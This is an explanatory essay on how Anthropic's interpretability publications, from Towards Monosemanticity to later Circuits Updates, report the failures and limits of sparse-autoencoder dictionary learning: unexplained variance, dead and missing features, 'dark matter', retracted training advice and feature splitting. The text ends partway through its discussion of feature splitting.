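# How Anthropic's interpretability papers and Circuits Updates report the failures of their own methods

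## The papers, the monthly updates and the method they share

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, publishes its interpretability team's work on a website called the Transformer Circuits Thread. The team practises mechanistic interpretability, which means reverse engineering a trained neural network into parts that people can understand. The researchers publish directly on the site, without a journal or conference, and decide themselves what to correct. In many of these publications they also state where their methods fail, such as how much of a model the methods leave unexplained or which earlier claims no longer hold.

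The Thread continues an older series of articles on the site Distill about image-recognition networks. In December 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues extended that work to language models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, starting with the smallest models they could build.

### Long papers and Circuits Updates

A long paper on the Thread resembles a journal article with much more material attached. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) has a main text, appendices, comments from outside researchers, and a browser for inspecting what the method found in 90 separate runs.

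A Circuits Update is a collection of short notes, each signed by the few people who did the work. The earliest, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), contains eight notes, a digest of new comments and a reading list. It opens with a notice, which Anthropic has kept almost word for word ever since, asking readers to treat the results "like those of a colleague sharing some thoughts or preliminary experiments" at a lab meeting, and not as a finished paper. Some notes preview research that will later become a paper, while others make points too minor for one.

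That notice applies to the corrections as much as to the findings. When the team retracts a recommendation from an earlier update, both the recommendation and the retraction rest on the kind of evidence people share in a lab meeting.

The updates appear about once every two months, although the team calls them monthly, as in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) for September. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated copy of the site's feed, lists nineteen between May 2023 and June 2026, eight of them from 2024. The feed also contains short notes with their own pages, which fall somewhere between papers and updates.

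The team published the theory behind the method in *Toy Models of Superposition* in September 2022. *Towards Monosemanticity*, published on 4 October 2023, applied the method to a language model with a single layer. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published on 21 May 2024, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Two more papers followed on 27 March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* set out a way to draw the steps a model takes on one prompt, using a cross-layer transcoder, which is a relative of the sparse autoencoder. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applied that technique to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

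The team's research has since covered a wider range of topics. In 2026 it published papers on emotion concepts, on training Claude to describe its own internal state in words, and on the small part of that state which Claude can report. The team still used sparse autoencoders, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June introduced a new variant of them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for October contains only a short note on a "lens" for reading concepts out of a model's middle layers. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had moved away from its earlier aim of completely decomposing models and towards research that could help safety work within about 18 months.

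### Transformers, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token position has a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Attention heads move information from one position to another. MLP layers work on each position separately. Each artificial neuron in an MLP layer takes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers and applies a simple function to it, often ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The model converts the final list into a score for every possible next token.

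*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a note published on the Thread in August 2026, gives a small example in which a one-layer model has to finish the word ACETYLCHOLINE after "IN". The model's answer is the sum of three contributions. The direct path from the current token gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the MLP path to "ATION". The correct ending, "E", is the only continuation that all three paths score fairly highly, so anyone who studied just one path would predict the wrong continuation.

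Elhage and colleagues had studied only models with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers. A real model such as GPT-3 has 96 layers and alternates attention with MLPs. Bricken and colleagues therefore studied a model with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons, which they described as "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand".

Reading an MLP layer neuron by neuron is difficult because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A well-known example is a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In the one-layer language model, Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

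Superposition is the team's main hypothesis about why this happens. A network may represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, which is a direction in the space of activations. Two neurons can represent three concepts if the concepts' directions are 120 degrees apart. When one concept is active at strength 1, the other two read −0.5, which a ReLU sets to zero. When two concepts are active together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works only if the concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time and few occur together. Most concepts in text are sparse. Arabic script, for example, makes up 0.13% of the tokens on which Bricken and colleagues trained their model.

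The team calls such a direction a feature, though the term has never had a settled definition. In May 2023 Anthropic's researchers wrote that "we don't really know what a 'feature' is", and added that the idea was central to their research agenda. Five months later Bricken and colleagues left open whether models really consist of features or features are a convenient description after the fact.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata challenges the superposition hypothesis itself. He argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the polysemantic neurons of Inception v1, a network he had helped to study in the original Circuits work, and instead blames flaws in the architecture and weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, he finds 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. A companion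 study of language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons in those models are sparse and that short descriptions can capture them.

Work from Anthropic's fellowship programme supports the same conclusion. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct looks polysemantic because it fires both on a question about a password-cracking tool and on a question about a Gospel. But in both cases it adds the token "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is consistent with the older observation that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, but it weakens the argument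 that researchers must replace neurons with something else before they can interpret a model. Nearly all the methods on the Thread since 2023 start from that argument.

### The sparse autoencoder

*Toy Models of Superposition* proposed avoiding superposition by training a model that has none. A year later, Bricken and colleagues reported that this does not work. They had forced models to use very few neurons at a time, in the extreme case only one, and the neurons were still polysemantic.

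A calculation with a single neuron shows why training can favour a neuron with two meanings. Suppose the text contains four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by its own next token, and the neuron can only be on or off. If it fires on A alone, the model predicts perfectly in A but has to split its probability evenly among three tokens in the other situations, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training minimises loss, so it favours the second arrangement.

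The remaining option was to leave the model alone and take its activations apart afterwards. Dictionary learning does this by searching for a large set of directions such that every activation is approximately the sum of a few of them. Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activations from features. Its encoder takes an activation vector *x*, here the outputs of all 512 neurons at one token, and computes a strength for each feature:

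*f* = ReLU(*W*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*W* is a matrix of learned weights, and *b* and *c* are learned offsets. Because of the ReLU, a strength is either zero or positive. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the feature directions *d*, each multiplied by its strength:

*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each direction has length 1. Without that rule, training could shrink all the strengths and lengthen the directions to make up for it, which would defeat the penalty in the loss:

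loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ)

The reconstruction error is the squared distance between *x* and *x̂*. The L1 penalty is the sum of the strengths multiplied by a number λ that the researchers choose. The researchers would like to limit the number of active features, but that count changes in jumps, so gradient-based training can't minimize it directly. The sum of strengths changes smoothly, and penalizing it pushes weak features all the way to zero, but it also reduces the strong ones.

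A layer with two neurons shows how minimizing the loss can make feature strengths too low. Suppose the activation is (3, 1), the offset *b* is zero, and the dictionary contains two features, one pointing along each neuron. For a given λ, the loss is lowest when each strength is λ/2 below its true value, or zero if that would be negative.

| λ | Strengths | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
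|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 and 1 | (3, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.5 and 0.5 | (2.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2 and 0 | (2, 0) | 2 | 4 | 6 |

At λ = 2, only one feature remains active, which is the sparsity the method aims for. But the reconstruction omits the weaker feature and gives the stronger one a value of 2 instead of its true value, 3.

A larger dictionary reduces this problem. If we add a third feature that points straight at (3, 1), the best solution at λ = 2 uses that feature alone, with a squared error of 1 and a loss of about 5.3. But the new feature represents the combination of the other two, so it is narrower than either. Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. They wrote that the L1 penalty might have been pushing towards overly specific features, although they suspected that the model really does represent "the"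 in physics separately to some extent.

Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they trained the autoencoders on 8 billion activations. Most of their analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 features. Of these, 168 were dead, meaning that they fired on none of 100 million examples, and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million. The team knew of stronger algorithms for dictionary learning but chose sparse autoencoders, partly because they cope better with very large datasets and partly because the team worried that a stronger algorithm might find features in the activations that the model itself cannot use. But Anthropic's researchers had pointed out in May 2023 that sparse autoencoders were more fragile and more sensitive to their training settings.

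Some of the features responded mostly to one kind of text. One responds to Arabic script. Of the tokens on which it fires, 81% are Arabic, but the share ranges from 98% where it fires strongly to only 25% at its weakest activations. When the researchers subtracted this feature from the model's activations, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron performed the same function. The researchers said they chose this feature and three others for detailed study because these were easy to analyse.

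### No single measure of success

The table above shows why researchers can't judge this method by its loss on new data, as they can in most of machine learning. The loss is lowest at λ = 0, where the two features are just the two neurons again and researchers have learned nothing. Each row is the best solution for its own λ, and the arithmetic can't be used to determine which λ is right. Bricken and colleagues wrote that they had spent quite some time looking for an equivalent measure for this method and "have yet to find anything satisfactory".

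In May 2023 Anthropic's researchers suggested that the right features might be those that give the simplest description of the activations. They measured simplicity by the total information needed to write down both the dictionary of features and the feature strengths. A larger dictionary takes more information to store, but it can make the strengths sparser, so they take less. The researchers tested the idea on artificial data in which they knew the true number of features, and the best trade-off between information and error appeared at exactly that number. They wrote that finding the same pattern in a real model would be significant evidence that real features exist.

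It did not carry over to a real language model, where the team had found by October that total information generally failed to track either sparsity or how interpretable the features looked. Runs with hundreds of features active at once could score better than sparser ones. Anthropic's January *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes how a similar hope failed on small networks that classify handwritten digits. The researchers looked for a bend in the curve of reconstruction error, after which extra features would stop helping much, but found none. To get the error low, they needed either about as many features as there were images or many features active on each image.

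Bricken and colleagues used several signals together to evaluate the autoencoder. They inspected features by hand, tracked how many were alive and how often each fired, measured reconstruction error, and tested the method on toy models where they knew the answer. They also measured loss recovered, the share of the layer's contribution to prediction that the reconstruction preserves, but warned against relying heavily on it.

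They trusted human judgement more than any other measure. One author rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which was which, looking at weak activations as well as strong ones. On a scale where the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, the median feature scored 12. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not even guess what it represented. Automated ratings by Claude also favoured the features. But the human result rests on that one author's ratings, and it shows only that the features make sense to people. It does not show whether they are the features the model uses or whether the dictionary has found all of them, and the team described itself as to some extent "wandering in the dark".

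### Three kinds of correction

The team's admissions of failure vary in importance, and it helps to sort them by when they appear and how much of the original claim still holds.

When a paper includes a limitation at publication, readers see it alongside the claim. Bricken and colleagues, for instance, wrote in their paper that the question they were least able to answer was how much of the MLP layer their features explain. Long papers on the Thread usually list such limitations in passages of caveats or, in later years, in a limitations section.

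Some later work narrows an earlier claim without retracting it. The toy models of 2022 had suggested that features spread out evenly because they interfere with one another, but in 2023 Bricken and colleagues wrote that this picture lacked something crucial, since related features in a real model cluster together. In the October 2026 update, Anthropic's researchers reported that the lens they had published in July averages over some positions so noisy that they corrupt the result, and they offered a fix. Other old results hold up when the team rechecks them. In September 2025 the researchers noticed that translations of the same text share more active features the longer the text is, and worried that stray activations might be inflating a finding in the *Biology* paper. They compared the first and last sentences of paired English and French paragraphs and concluded that the sharing increases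 because the model understands more as it reads on.

In a withdrawal, the team takes back a claim or advice. Its verdict on models without superposition was a withdrawal because the team had proposed that approach itself. Other withdrawals concern training advice, such as the team's January 2024 recommendation of "ghost grads", a technique for reviving dead features. The team has since added a note above the original text, "Our views on ghost grads have changed," which refers readers to the March 2024 update.

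Besides adding such notes, Anthropic publishes comments on its papers, by outsiders and by the authors, and lists new ones in the updates so that readers will notice them. Some come from people who reviewed a draft. In a comment on *Towards Monosemanticity*, Neel Nanda reported repeating the work on a different one-layer model. He confirmed the core results, but more than half of his features formed a cluster that almost never fired. Nearly all the features in that cluster shared one encoder direction, which he could not interpret, and on one input 95% of the cluster fired at once. This is useful evidence against the method's tidier results, and it appears on the same page as those results. It still falls short of independent peer review, because the authors had invited comments from researchers they had already discussed the work with, and Nanda had co-written the Thread's first long paper.

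Anthropic is also less systematic about adding notes to old pages than the ghost grads example suggests. The May 2023 update still recommends total information as an effective way to find the correct number of features in synthetic data, with no note that the idea failed on a real model five months later.

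## What the learned features leave out

### Loss recovered

To calculate loss recovered, Bricken and colleagues ran the one-layer model intact, then with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the MLP layer's activations, and then with those activations set to zero, which removes the layer's contribution. A model's loss is its average prediction error. Here it is lowest for the intact model and highest with the layer zeroed, and loss recovered is the share of that gap that the reconstruction closes:

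loss recovered = (loss when zeroed − loss with reconstruction) ÷ (loss when zeroed − loss when intact)

The dictionary of 4,096 features recovered 79% of the loss added by zeroing the layer, and a dictionary of 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. If the loss were 3.00 for the intact model and 4.00 with the layer zeroed (invented numbers), the two reconstructions would give losses of 3.21 and 3.055. Both runs used the same sparsity penalty, so having 32 times as many features closed about three quarters of the gap left by the smaller dictionary.

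Bricken and colleagues told readers to take these percentages "with a significant grain of salt". Their main concern was a long tail of rare features. A dictionary learns the common features first, and these recover most of the loss because they affect many predictions. Each further percentage point takes more features than the one before, so a dictionary that recovers 94.5% of the loss could still be missing more features than it contains.

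The score also includes the contribution of every feature, including those nobody can interpret. Bricken and colleagues suspected that some of their features still had several meanings when weakly active. The layer's own 512 neurons would recover 100% of the loss, even though people can't interpret the typical neuron.

The researchers still thought the 79% measured something real, because removing individual features, such as the one for Arabic script, made predictions worse in the expected way. A stricter test would replace each feature's strength with a value that another language model predicts from a written explanation of the feature. They estimated that this would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for 100,000 features and a single text of 4,096 tokens.

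The score also depends on the baseline. In their survey of the field, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that some researchers set activations to zero and others set them to their average, and that the two kinds of score are not comparable. In the invented example, if setting activations to their average gave a loss of 3.50, the reconstruction that recovered 79% would recover only 58%.

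In April 2024, Anthropic published results for nine dictionaries of 131,072 features each, from small models and with three settings of the sparsity penalty λ:

| Where the activations come from | λ | Active features per token | Normalised squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 2 | 99.6 | 0.031 | 98.3% |
| One-layer model, MLP | 5 | 38.7 | 0.066 | 96.4% |
| One-layer model, MLP | 10 | 20.1 | 0.131 | 91.4% |
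| Four-layer model, MLP | 2 | 264.0 | 0.068 | 96.8% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 5 | 69.9 | 0.125 | 92.9% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 10 | 26.5 | 0.185 | 88.4% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

As in the two-neuron example, a stronger penalty reduces the number of active features but increases the error, and here it also lowers the loss recovered. Recovering 98% of the loss takes about a hundred active features per token, which makes each token harder to explain. At λ = 5, the dictionary for the four-layer model's MLP uses nearly twice as many features per token as the one for the one-layer model, yet recovers less of the loss. The residual-stream rows have a different baseline, because removing the residual stream deletes everything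 the model has computed so far, not just one layer's contribution.

Even the number of active features was unstable. In some cases, Anthropic's researchers found that training for twice as long with half as many features changed the error by less than 1% but cut the number of active features by 30%. They said they had worked only on lowering the training loss and had not dealt with the fact that this loss isn't the ultimate objective.

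### Incompleteness in Claude 3 Sonnet

A month later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, described three much larger dictionaries trained on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations across tokens, leaving up to 35% unexplained. The paper gives a single lower bound for all three dictionaries, so it doesn't show how much the larger ones improved on the smallest.

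Many of the added features did nothing. The share of dead features, which here means features that fired on none of 10 million tokens, rose steeply with size:

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

In the April update, the team had used the same training recipe and reported less than 1% dead features and no problems with dictionaries of up to several million features. On Claude 3 Sonnet, however, a dictionary 32 times as large as the smallest had only about 12 times as many working features. Some of the "dead" features may just be rare. A feature that fires on one token in 12 million has a 43% chance of never firing in a sample of 10 million tokens.

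Templeton and colleagues also tested whether the dictionaries covered things the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. For each borough, the researchers gave the model a prompt containing the borough's name, took the five most active features on the last token, and had Claude write an explanation of each feature. A person then judged whether any explanation singled out that borough. In the largest dictionary, they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

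Whether a concept gets its own feature depends mainly on how often it appears in text. The researchers checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables). In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of living features. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By this rule, representing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens requires a dictionary with about a billion living features. The training data would probably have to grow in proportion, since an autoencoder needs several examples of a concept to learn it.

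A missing feature doesn't prove the information is missing from the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a model could represent by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state". The borough test counts only dedicated features, so the dictionary may still represent the other 40% of boroughs through combinations.

The authors did not think they had found "anywhere near" all the features, even in the one layer they studied, and thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short. Finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing power than training the model, so they concluded that the field needed far more efficient algorithms.

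Scaling Monosemanticity lists several problems that more features would not fix. A model may spread a single feature over several layers, in which case a dictionary trained on one layer captures only part of it. Using the residual stream helps because it sums the output of all earlier layers, but it doesn't include what later layers contribute. The L1 penalty also makes feature strengths too low, which the researchers believed did significant harm whatever the dictionary's size. They had tried a penalty based on the tanh function, which improved their measurements but made the features less interpretable, for reasons they did not know. The training text also contained no images and none of the chat-formatted conversations that Claude is trained to handle.

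In May 2026 Templeton and colleagues posted the paper on arXiv with an abstract, which the 2024 web version lacks. They end the abstract by stating that "our suite of features is incomplete" and that they lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations. The figures for explained variance and dead features have not changed. They made the same admission in the web version, but near the end, after announcing "high-quality features" in the opening and listing favourable results. Their concern about evaluation has shifted from whether the training objective was only a stand-in for interpretability to whether the features are faithful, which is a harder standard than making sense to people.

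An outside researcher raised a related problem in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*. For safety work, the number of features in a dictionary matters less than whether it contains the one you need. The researcher took 22 safety-relevant features from the smallest dictionary, such as those for phishing and betrayal, and found related features for only 7 of them in the largest. Because one person matched the features using short descriptions, the comparison could have missed some whose scope or label had changed. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a larger dictionary keeps everything a smaller one found and adds to it.

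The same notes give an example of the hidden meanings that Bricken and colleagues had warned about. Anthropic had named one feature after the Golden Gate Bridge because its strongest activations are nearly all about the bridge. The researcher estimated by eye from the published graph that these strong activations make up less than 10% of the feature's activations, and that the feature typically fires on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had acknowledged that features become less specific as they activate more weakly, but argued that this matters less than it seems because strong activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour.

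### Features too rare to find

In Anthropic's July 2024 update, Chris Olah, a co-founder of the company, considered what the missing features might be. The largest dictionary had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude can also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such shops, streets and parks. That suggests at least a hundred times as many features as the roughly 13 million the team had found, each correspondingly rarer in the training text. He added that Claude can answer questions about him, although the team was a long way from finding a "Chris Olah" feature. Models may also have features that each store one memorised passage, and there could be many of these, each extremely rare.

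Olah called the features that dictionary learning misses a possible "dark matter" of neural networks. Astronomers first used the term for any matter they could not see but whose influence they could detect. He compared dictionary learning to a telescope that first showed the brightest stars and shows fainter ones as it improves. The rarest features might never be found unless someone develops a method that is orders of magnitude more efficient, and Olah was very unsure whether that was possible. He also thought that rare features would matter less than common ones.

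His estimate depends on the assumption, which he does not prove, that the model has a separate feature for each thing it knows about. Claude could instead represent a coffee shop by combining features for coffee, a street and a neighbourhood, just as it might represent New York City by combining two broader features. If it does this for most rare things, the number of missing features could be far smaller than he estimates.

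A second note in the same update shows that the gaps extend beyond rare concepts. Turner, Jermyn and Batson tested features that Templeton and colleagues had presented as clear examples, including features for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how relevant each concept was to 160,000 short pieces of text. The features did not fire on most of the pieces that Claude rated as highly relevant. For instance, the brain science feature did not fire anywhere in a passage about how scar tissue stops nerve fibres from growing.

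Other features often fired where the original did not. The researchers found one such feature near the word "brain". For tourist attractions, a single feature about the history of such places fired in every highly relevant piece of text. But the researchers could not account for all clear cases of a concept by combining interpretable features. Their worst-case explanation was dark matter, meaning that the dictionaries might not capture the breadth of what Claude knows, even about important topics.

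Features too rare to find could together leave a noticeable share of the activations unexplained. Templeton and colleagues speculated that their frequency results reflect Zipf's law, under which the *n*th most common item occurs in proportion to 1/*n*. The sum of 1/*n* over the 12 million most common features is about 17. Extending it to 1.2 billion, which is Olah's factor of a hundred, adds about 4.6. By this rough calculation, if the law held that far, the missing features would make up about a fifth of all feature occurrences, even though each one is almost never active.

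### Predicting the error

Three months after Olah's note, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined the unexplained part in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. A team at OpenAI had found that reconstruction error falls as dictionaries grow, but that the best-fitting curve levels off above zero. Engels and colleagues wanted to know what makes up the error that remains. Anthropic's model weights are not public, so they used 329 autoencoders that other groups had released for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1.

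For each activation *x*, they computed the error vector, which is *x* minus its reconstruction. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 activations to predict this error from *x* alone, then tested the regressions on another 97,000. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average. If the errors were random noise, R² would be close to 0.

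In their abstract, Engels and colleagues report that a linear prediction captures about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm, or length. In the detailed results, R² ranged from 15% to 72% for the vector and from 70% to 95% for the squared norm. The vector's R² was lower for larger dictionaries and for those with more active features. In most layers, the norm was predicted much less well from the current token alone, so differences in how hard individual words are to reconstruct don't fully explain the result.

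The "about half" figure is an average of the R² scores that Engels and colleagues computed separately for each coordinate of the error vector. Shi and colleagues point out that this average is not the same as the share of the total error explained. Suppose a vector has two coordinates, the first with a variance of 9 and the second with a variance of 1. If the regression predicts one coordinate perfectly and the other not at all, the average score is 50% whichever one it predicts, but it explains 90% of the total if it predicts the first and 10% if it predicts the second.

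The researchers concluded that the autoencoders mostly fail to learn large subspaces of the activations. Shrinkage explained only part of the error. The reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the original activations, but if that were the only cause, the predicted error would point in the same direction as *x*, with a cosine similarity close to 1 rather than the roughly 0.5 the researchers measured.

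They also compared dictionaries of different sizes on the same tokens. Multiplying a small dictionary's errors by a single number predicted a larger dictionary's errors well. The larger dictionary's errors were smaller overall but tended to be largest in the same contexts. This fits Olah's account only if the difficult contexts contain features too rare for either dictionary to learn. An equally good explanation is that those contexts contain something no dictionary of this kind can represent.

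To tell these possibilities apart, Engels and colleagues split the error into the part that the regression predicts, called linear error, and the remainder, called nonlinear error. In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, with the number of active features held fixed, linear error shrank as dictionaries grew while nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. In other layers, nonlinear error seemed to fall somewhat. The researchers inferred that the features not yet learned are mostly in the linear error.

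Their follow-up tests support this, though not by a wide margin. They trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its features scored about 5 percentage points lower on automated interpretability. Both tests used the errors of a single dictionary. Both parts of the error reduced the model's prediction accuracy, each roughly in proportion to its size.

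The researchers tried two repairs, with limited success. First, they kept the dictionary's feature directions but used a slower search to find better strengths for them. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% and left nonlinear error almost unchanged. They then tried to predict the errors from the autoencoder outputs of components that feed into the layer. The predictions explained 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error and at most about 10% of the total error.

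### Different meanings of dark matter

Olah used "dark matter" to mean features that are too rare for dictionary learning to find, while Engels and colleagues used it to mean variance in the activations that a dictionary does not reconstruct. Shi and colleagues list two further uses, both from Anthropic's later work on attribution graphs: the share of influence that passes through error nodes, and the share of prompts for which the researchers found no satisfying explanation. They warn against treating the figures for variance, influence and prompts as interchangeable estimates of how much remains unexplained.

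The borough test and the coffee shops are evidence about missing features, while the 65% of variance explained in Claude 3 Sonnet and the regressions on Gemma are about reconstruction. Loss recovered instead measures how much the imperfect reconstruction harms the model's predictions.

An experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues review, shows that a dictionary can explain most of the variance in activations while missing most of the features. The researchers built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions and trained dictionaries with 3,200 features on them. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, two popular kinds of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance but found only 7 to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. The artificial directions had none of the correlations that real concepts have, so these percentages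 may not carry over to language models. Still, the result shows that a dictionary that explains 65% of the variance has not necessarily found 65% of the features.

Variance is also an unreliable guide to what matters for behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 Anthropic experiment in which researchers split concept vectors into a small component, with a median of 6 to 7% of the variance, and a large remainder. When they swapped the small component for that of another concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the remainder. This result and the finding on Gemma that errors do harm in proportion to their size can both hold, because the Gemma experiment measured average prediction loss over ordinary text, while this one measured a particular answer to a particular kind of question. A dictionary could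 therefore explain most of the variance and still miss the part that determines a given answer.

### Competing explanations since 2025

Recent work suggests several reasons why dictionaries leave so much out, some of which could be fixed. One is that a general-purpose dictionary has to cover too many subjects. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports on autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 9B's activations on clinical text alone. Their error was smaller than that of the general-purpose autoencoders Engels and colleagues had studied, and less of it was linearly predictable. This fits the idea that linear error consists largely of features a dictionary can learn once it has room for them. Nonlinear error made up a larger share of what remained, so specialising did not solve that problem.

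Dictionaries also leave out features because of the text they are trained on. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives which features an ideal dictionary could leave in its error. It can stably omit a feature that varies widely while all the dictionary's own features are off. It cannot stably omit "labrador" if it contains "dog", because labradors appear only where dogs do, and the "dog" feature then has to absorb part of the labrador direction. When the researchers tested autoencoders trained on web text against other datasets, computer code produced the clearest violations of these conditions. Features that had learned formatting or individual bytes on the web responded to blank space in code, which suggests that the dictionaries lacked structure that would have been useful. Templeton and colleagues left chat-formatted text out of their training data, so their dictionaries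 may have similar gaps in the kind of text Claude handles most.

A more troubling possibility is that larger dictionaries use their new features on concepts they already cover instead of on rarer ones. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) treats training as a problem of allocating features to concepts. If every concept is either present or absent, one feature is enough for each, and a dictionary with *N* features learns the *N* most common concepts. This matches the link between frequency and features in Claude 3 Sonnet. But some concepts vary continuously. Models represent the days of the week, for instance, as points on a circle. A dictionary can cover a circle with four features or with dozens that each cover a shorter arc, and the training loss keeps falling slightly as it adds more.

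Whether continuous concepts crowd out rare ones in a dictionary depends on two rates. Suppose the frequency of the *i*th most common concept falls as *i*^−(1+α), and the loss on a continuous concept represented by *n* features falls as *n*^−β. If β is smaller than α, dividing a common continuous concept more finely reduces the loss more than learning rare concepts does, so the share of features that represent new concepts shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows. In one simulation with a single continuous concept, a dictionary of 100 million features learned only 3 million concepts.

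Michaud and colleagues could not tell whether real autoencoders behave this way, because nobody knows either rate for a real language model. More encouragingly, the autoencoders soon stopped adding features to the shape when the points in their artificial data varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle. The Claude 3 Sonnet results are also mildly reassuring, since the rarity of the rarest concept with its own feature kept pace with the number of living features across all three dictionaries. But that evidence stops at 12 million living features, and the simulation suggests that the problem becomes severe only in very large dictionaries.

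It is also unclear whether part of the error is permanent. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve that puts unexplained variance at about 31% with 16,000 features, 22% with a million, and 18.6% with an unlimited number. Shi and colleagues note that the last figure extrapolates beyond any dictionary yet measured and describes one family of methods. Another method might still do better, and the mathematical theory of superposition does not predict that some error must remain.

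## Features that divide as the dictionary grows

Larger dictionaries leave less unexplained, but they also split features that smaller dictionaries found into narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues named this feature splitting. Their clearest example involves base64, a code that writes data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Their dictionary of 512 features has one base64 feature, which seems to fire on every token of such a string. In the dictionary of 4,096, three features together cover those tokens, and the dictionary of 16,384 has many more.

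One of the three features fires mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. These two predict nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit feature gives digits much lower scores. The researchers attribute this to the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. It merges neighbouring digits into one token, so another digit almost never follows a single-digit token. The third feature at first seemed to follow no rule. Its strong response to the token ICAgICAg, which encodes six spaces in a row, led the researchers to find that it responds to base64 strings that encode readable text.

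Features for ordinary words split too. In the smallest dictionary, a feature for "the" in mathematical prose raises the scores of general words such as "denominator" and "remainder". In the dictionary of 16,384 features, a feature for "the" in writing about machine learning raises those of "dataset" and "classifier". Features from one dictionary could both split and merge to form those of the next, so the divisions did not form a tree.

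### The conjecture about true features

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features". Many of these would form tight clusters, pointing in nearly the same direction because they affect the model's predictions in similar ways. A dictionary too small for a whole cluster would learn a few broader features that cover roughly the same ground.

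If this conjecture is right, splitting is harmless because a small dictionary gives a fair summary of the model and a larger one adds detail, so researchers don't need to find the correct number of features. It also explained some features that had looked like bugs. Small dictionaries contained features that fired on every instance of a single token, such as a P at the start of a word. These seemed pointless, since the model can learn what usually follows a token without its MLP layer. Larger dictionaries instead had many features for P in different contexts, each with its own effect on the prediction.

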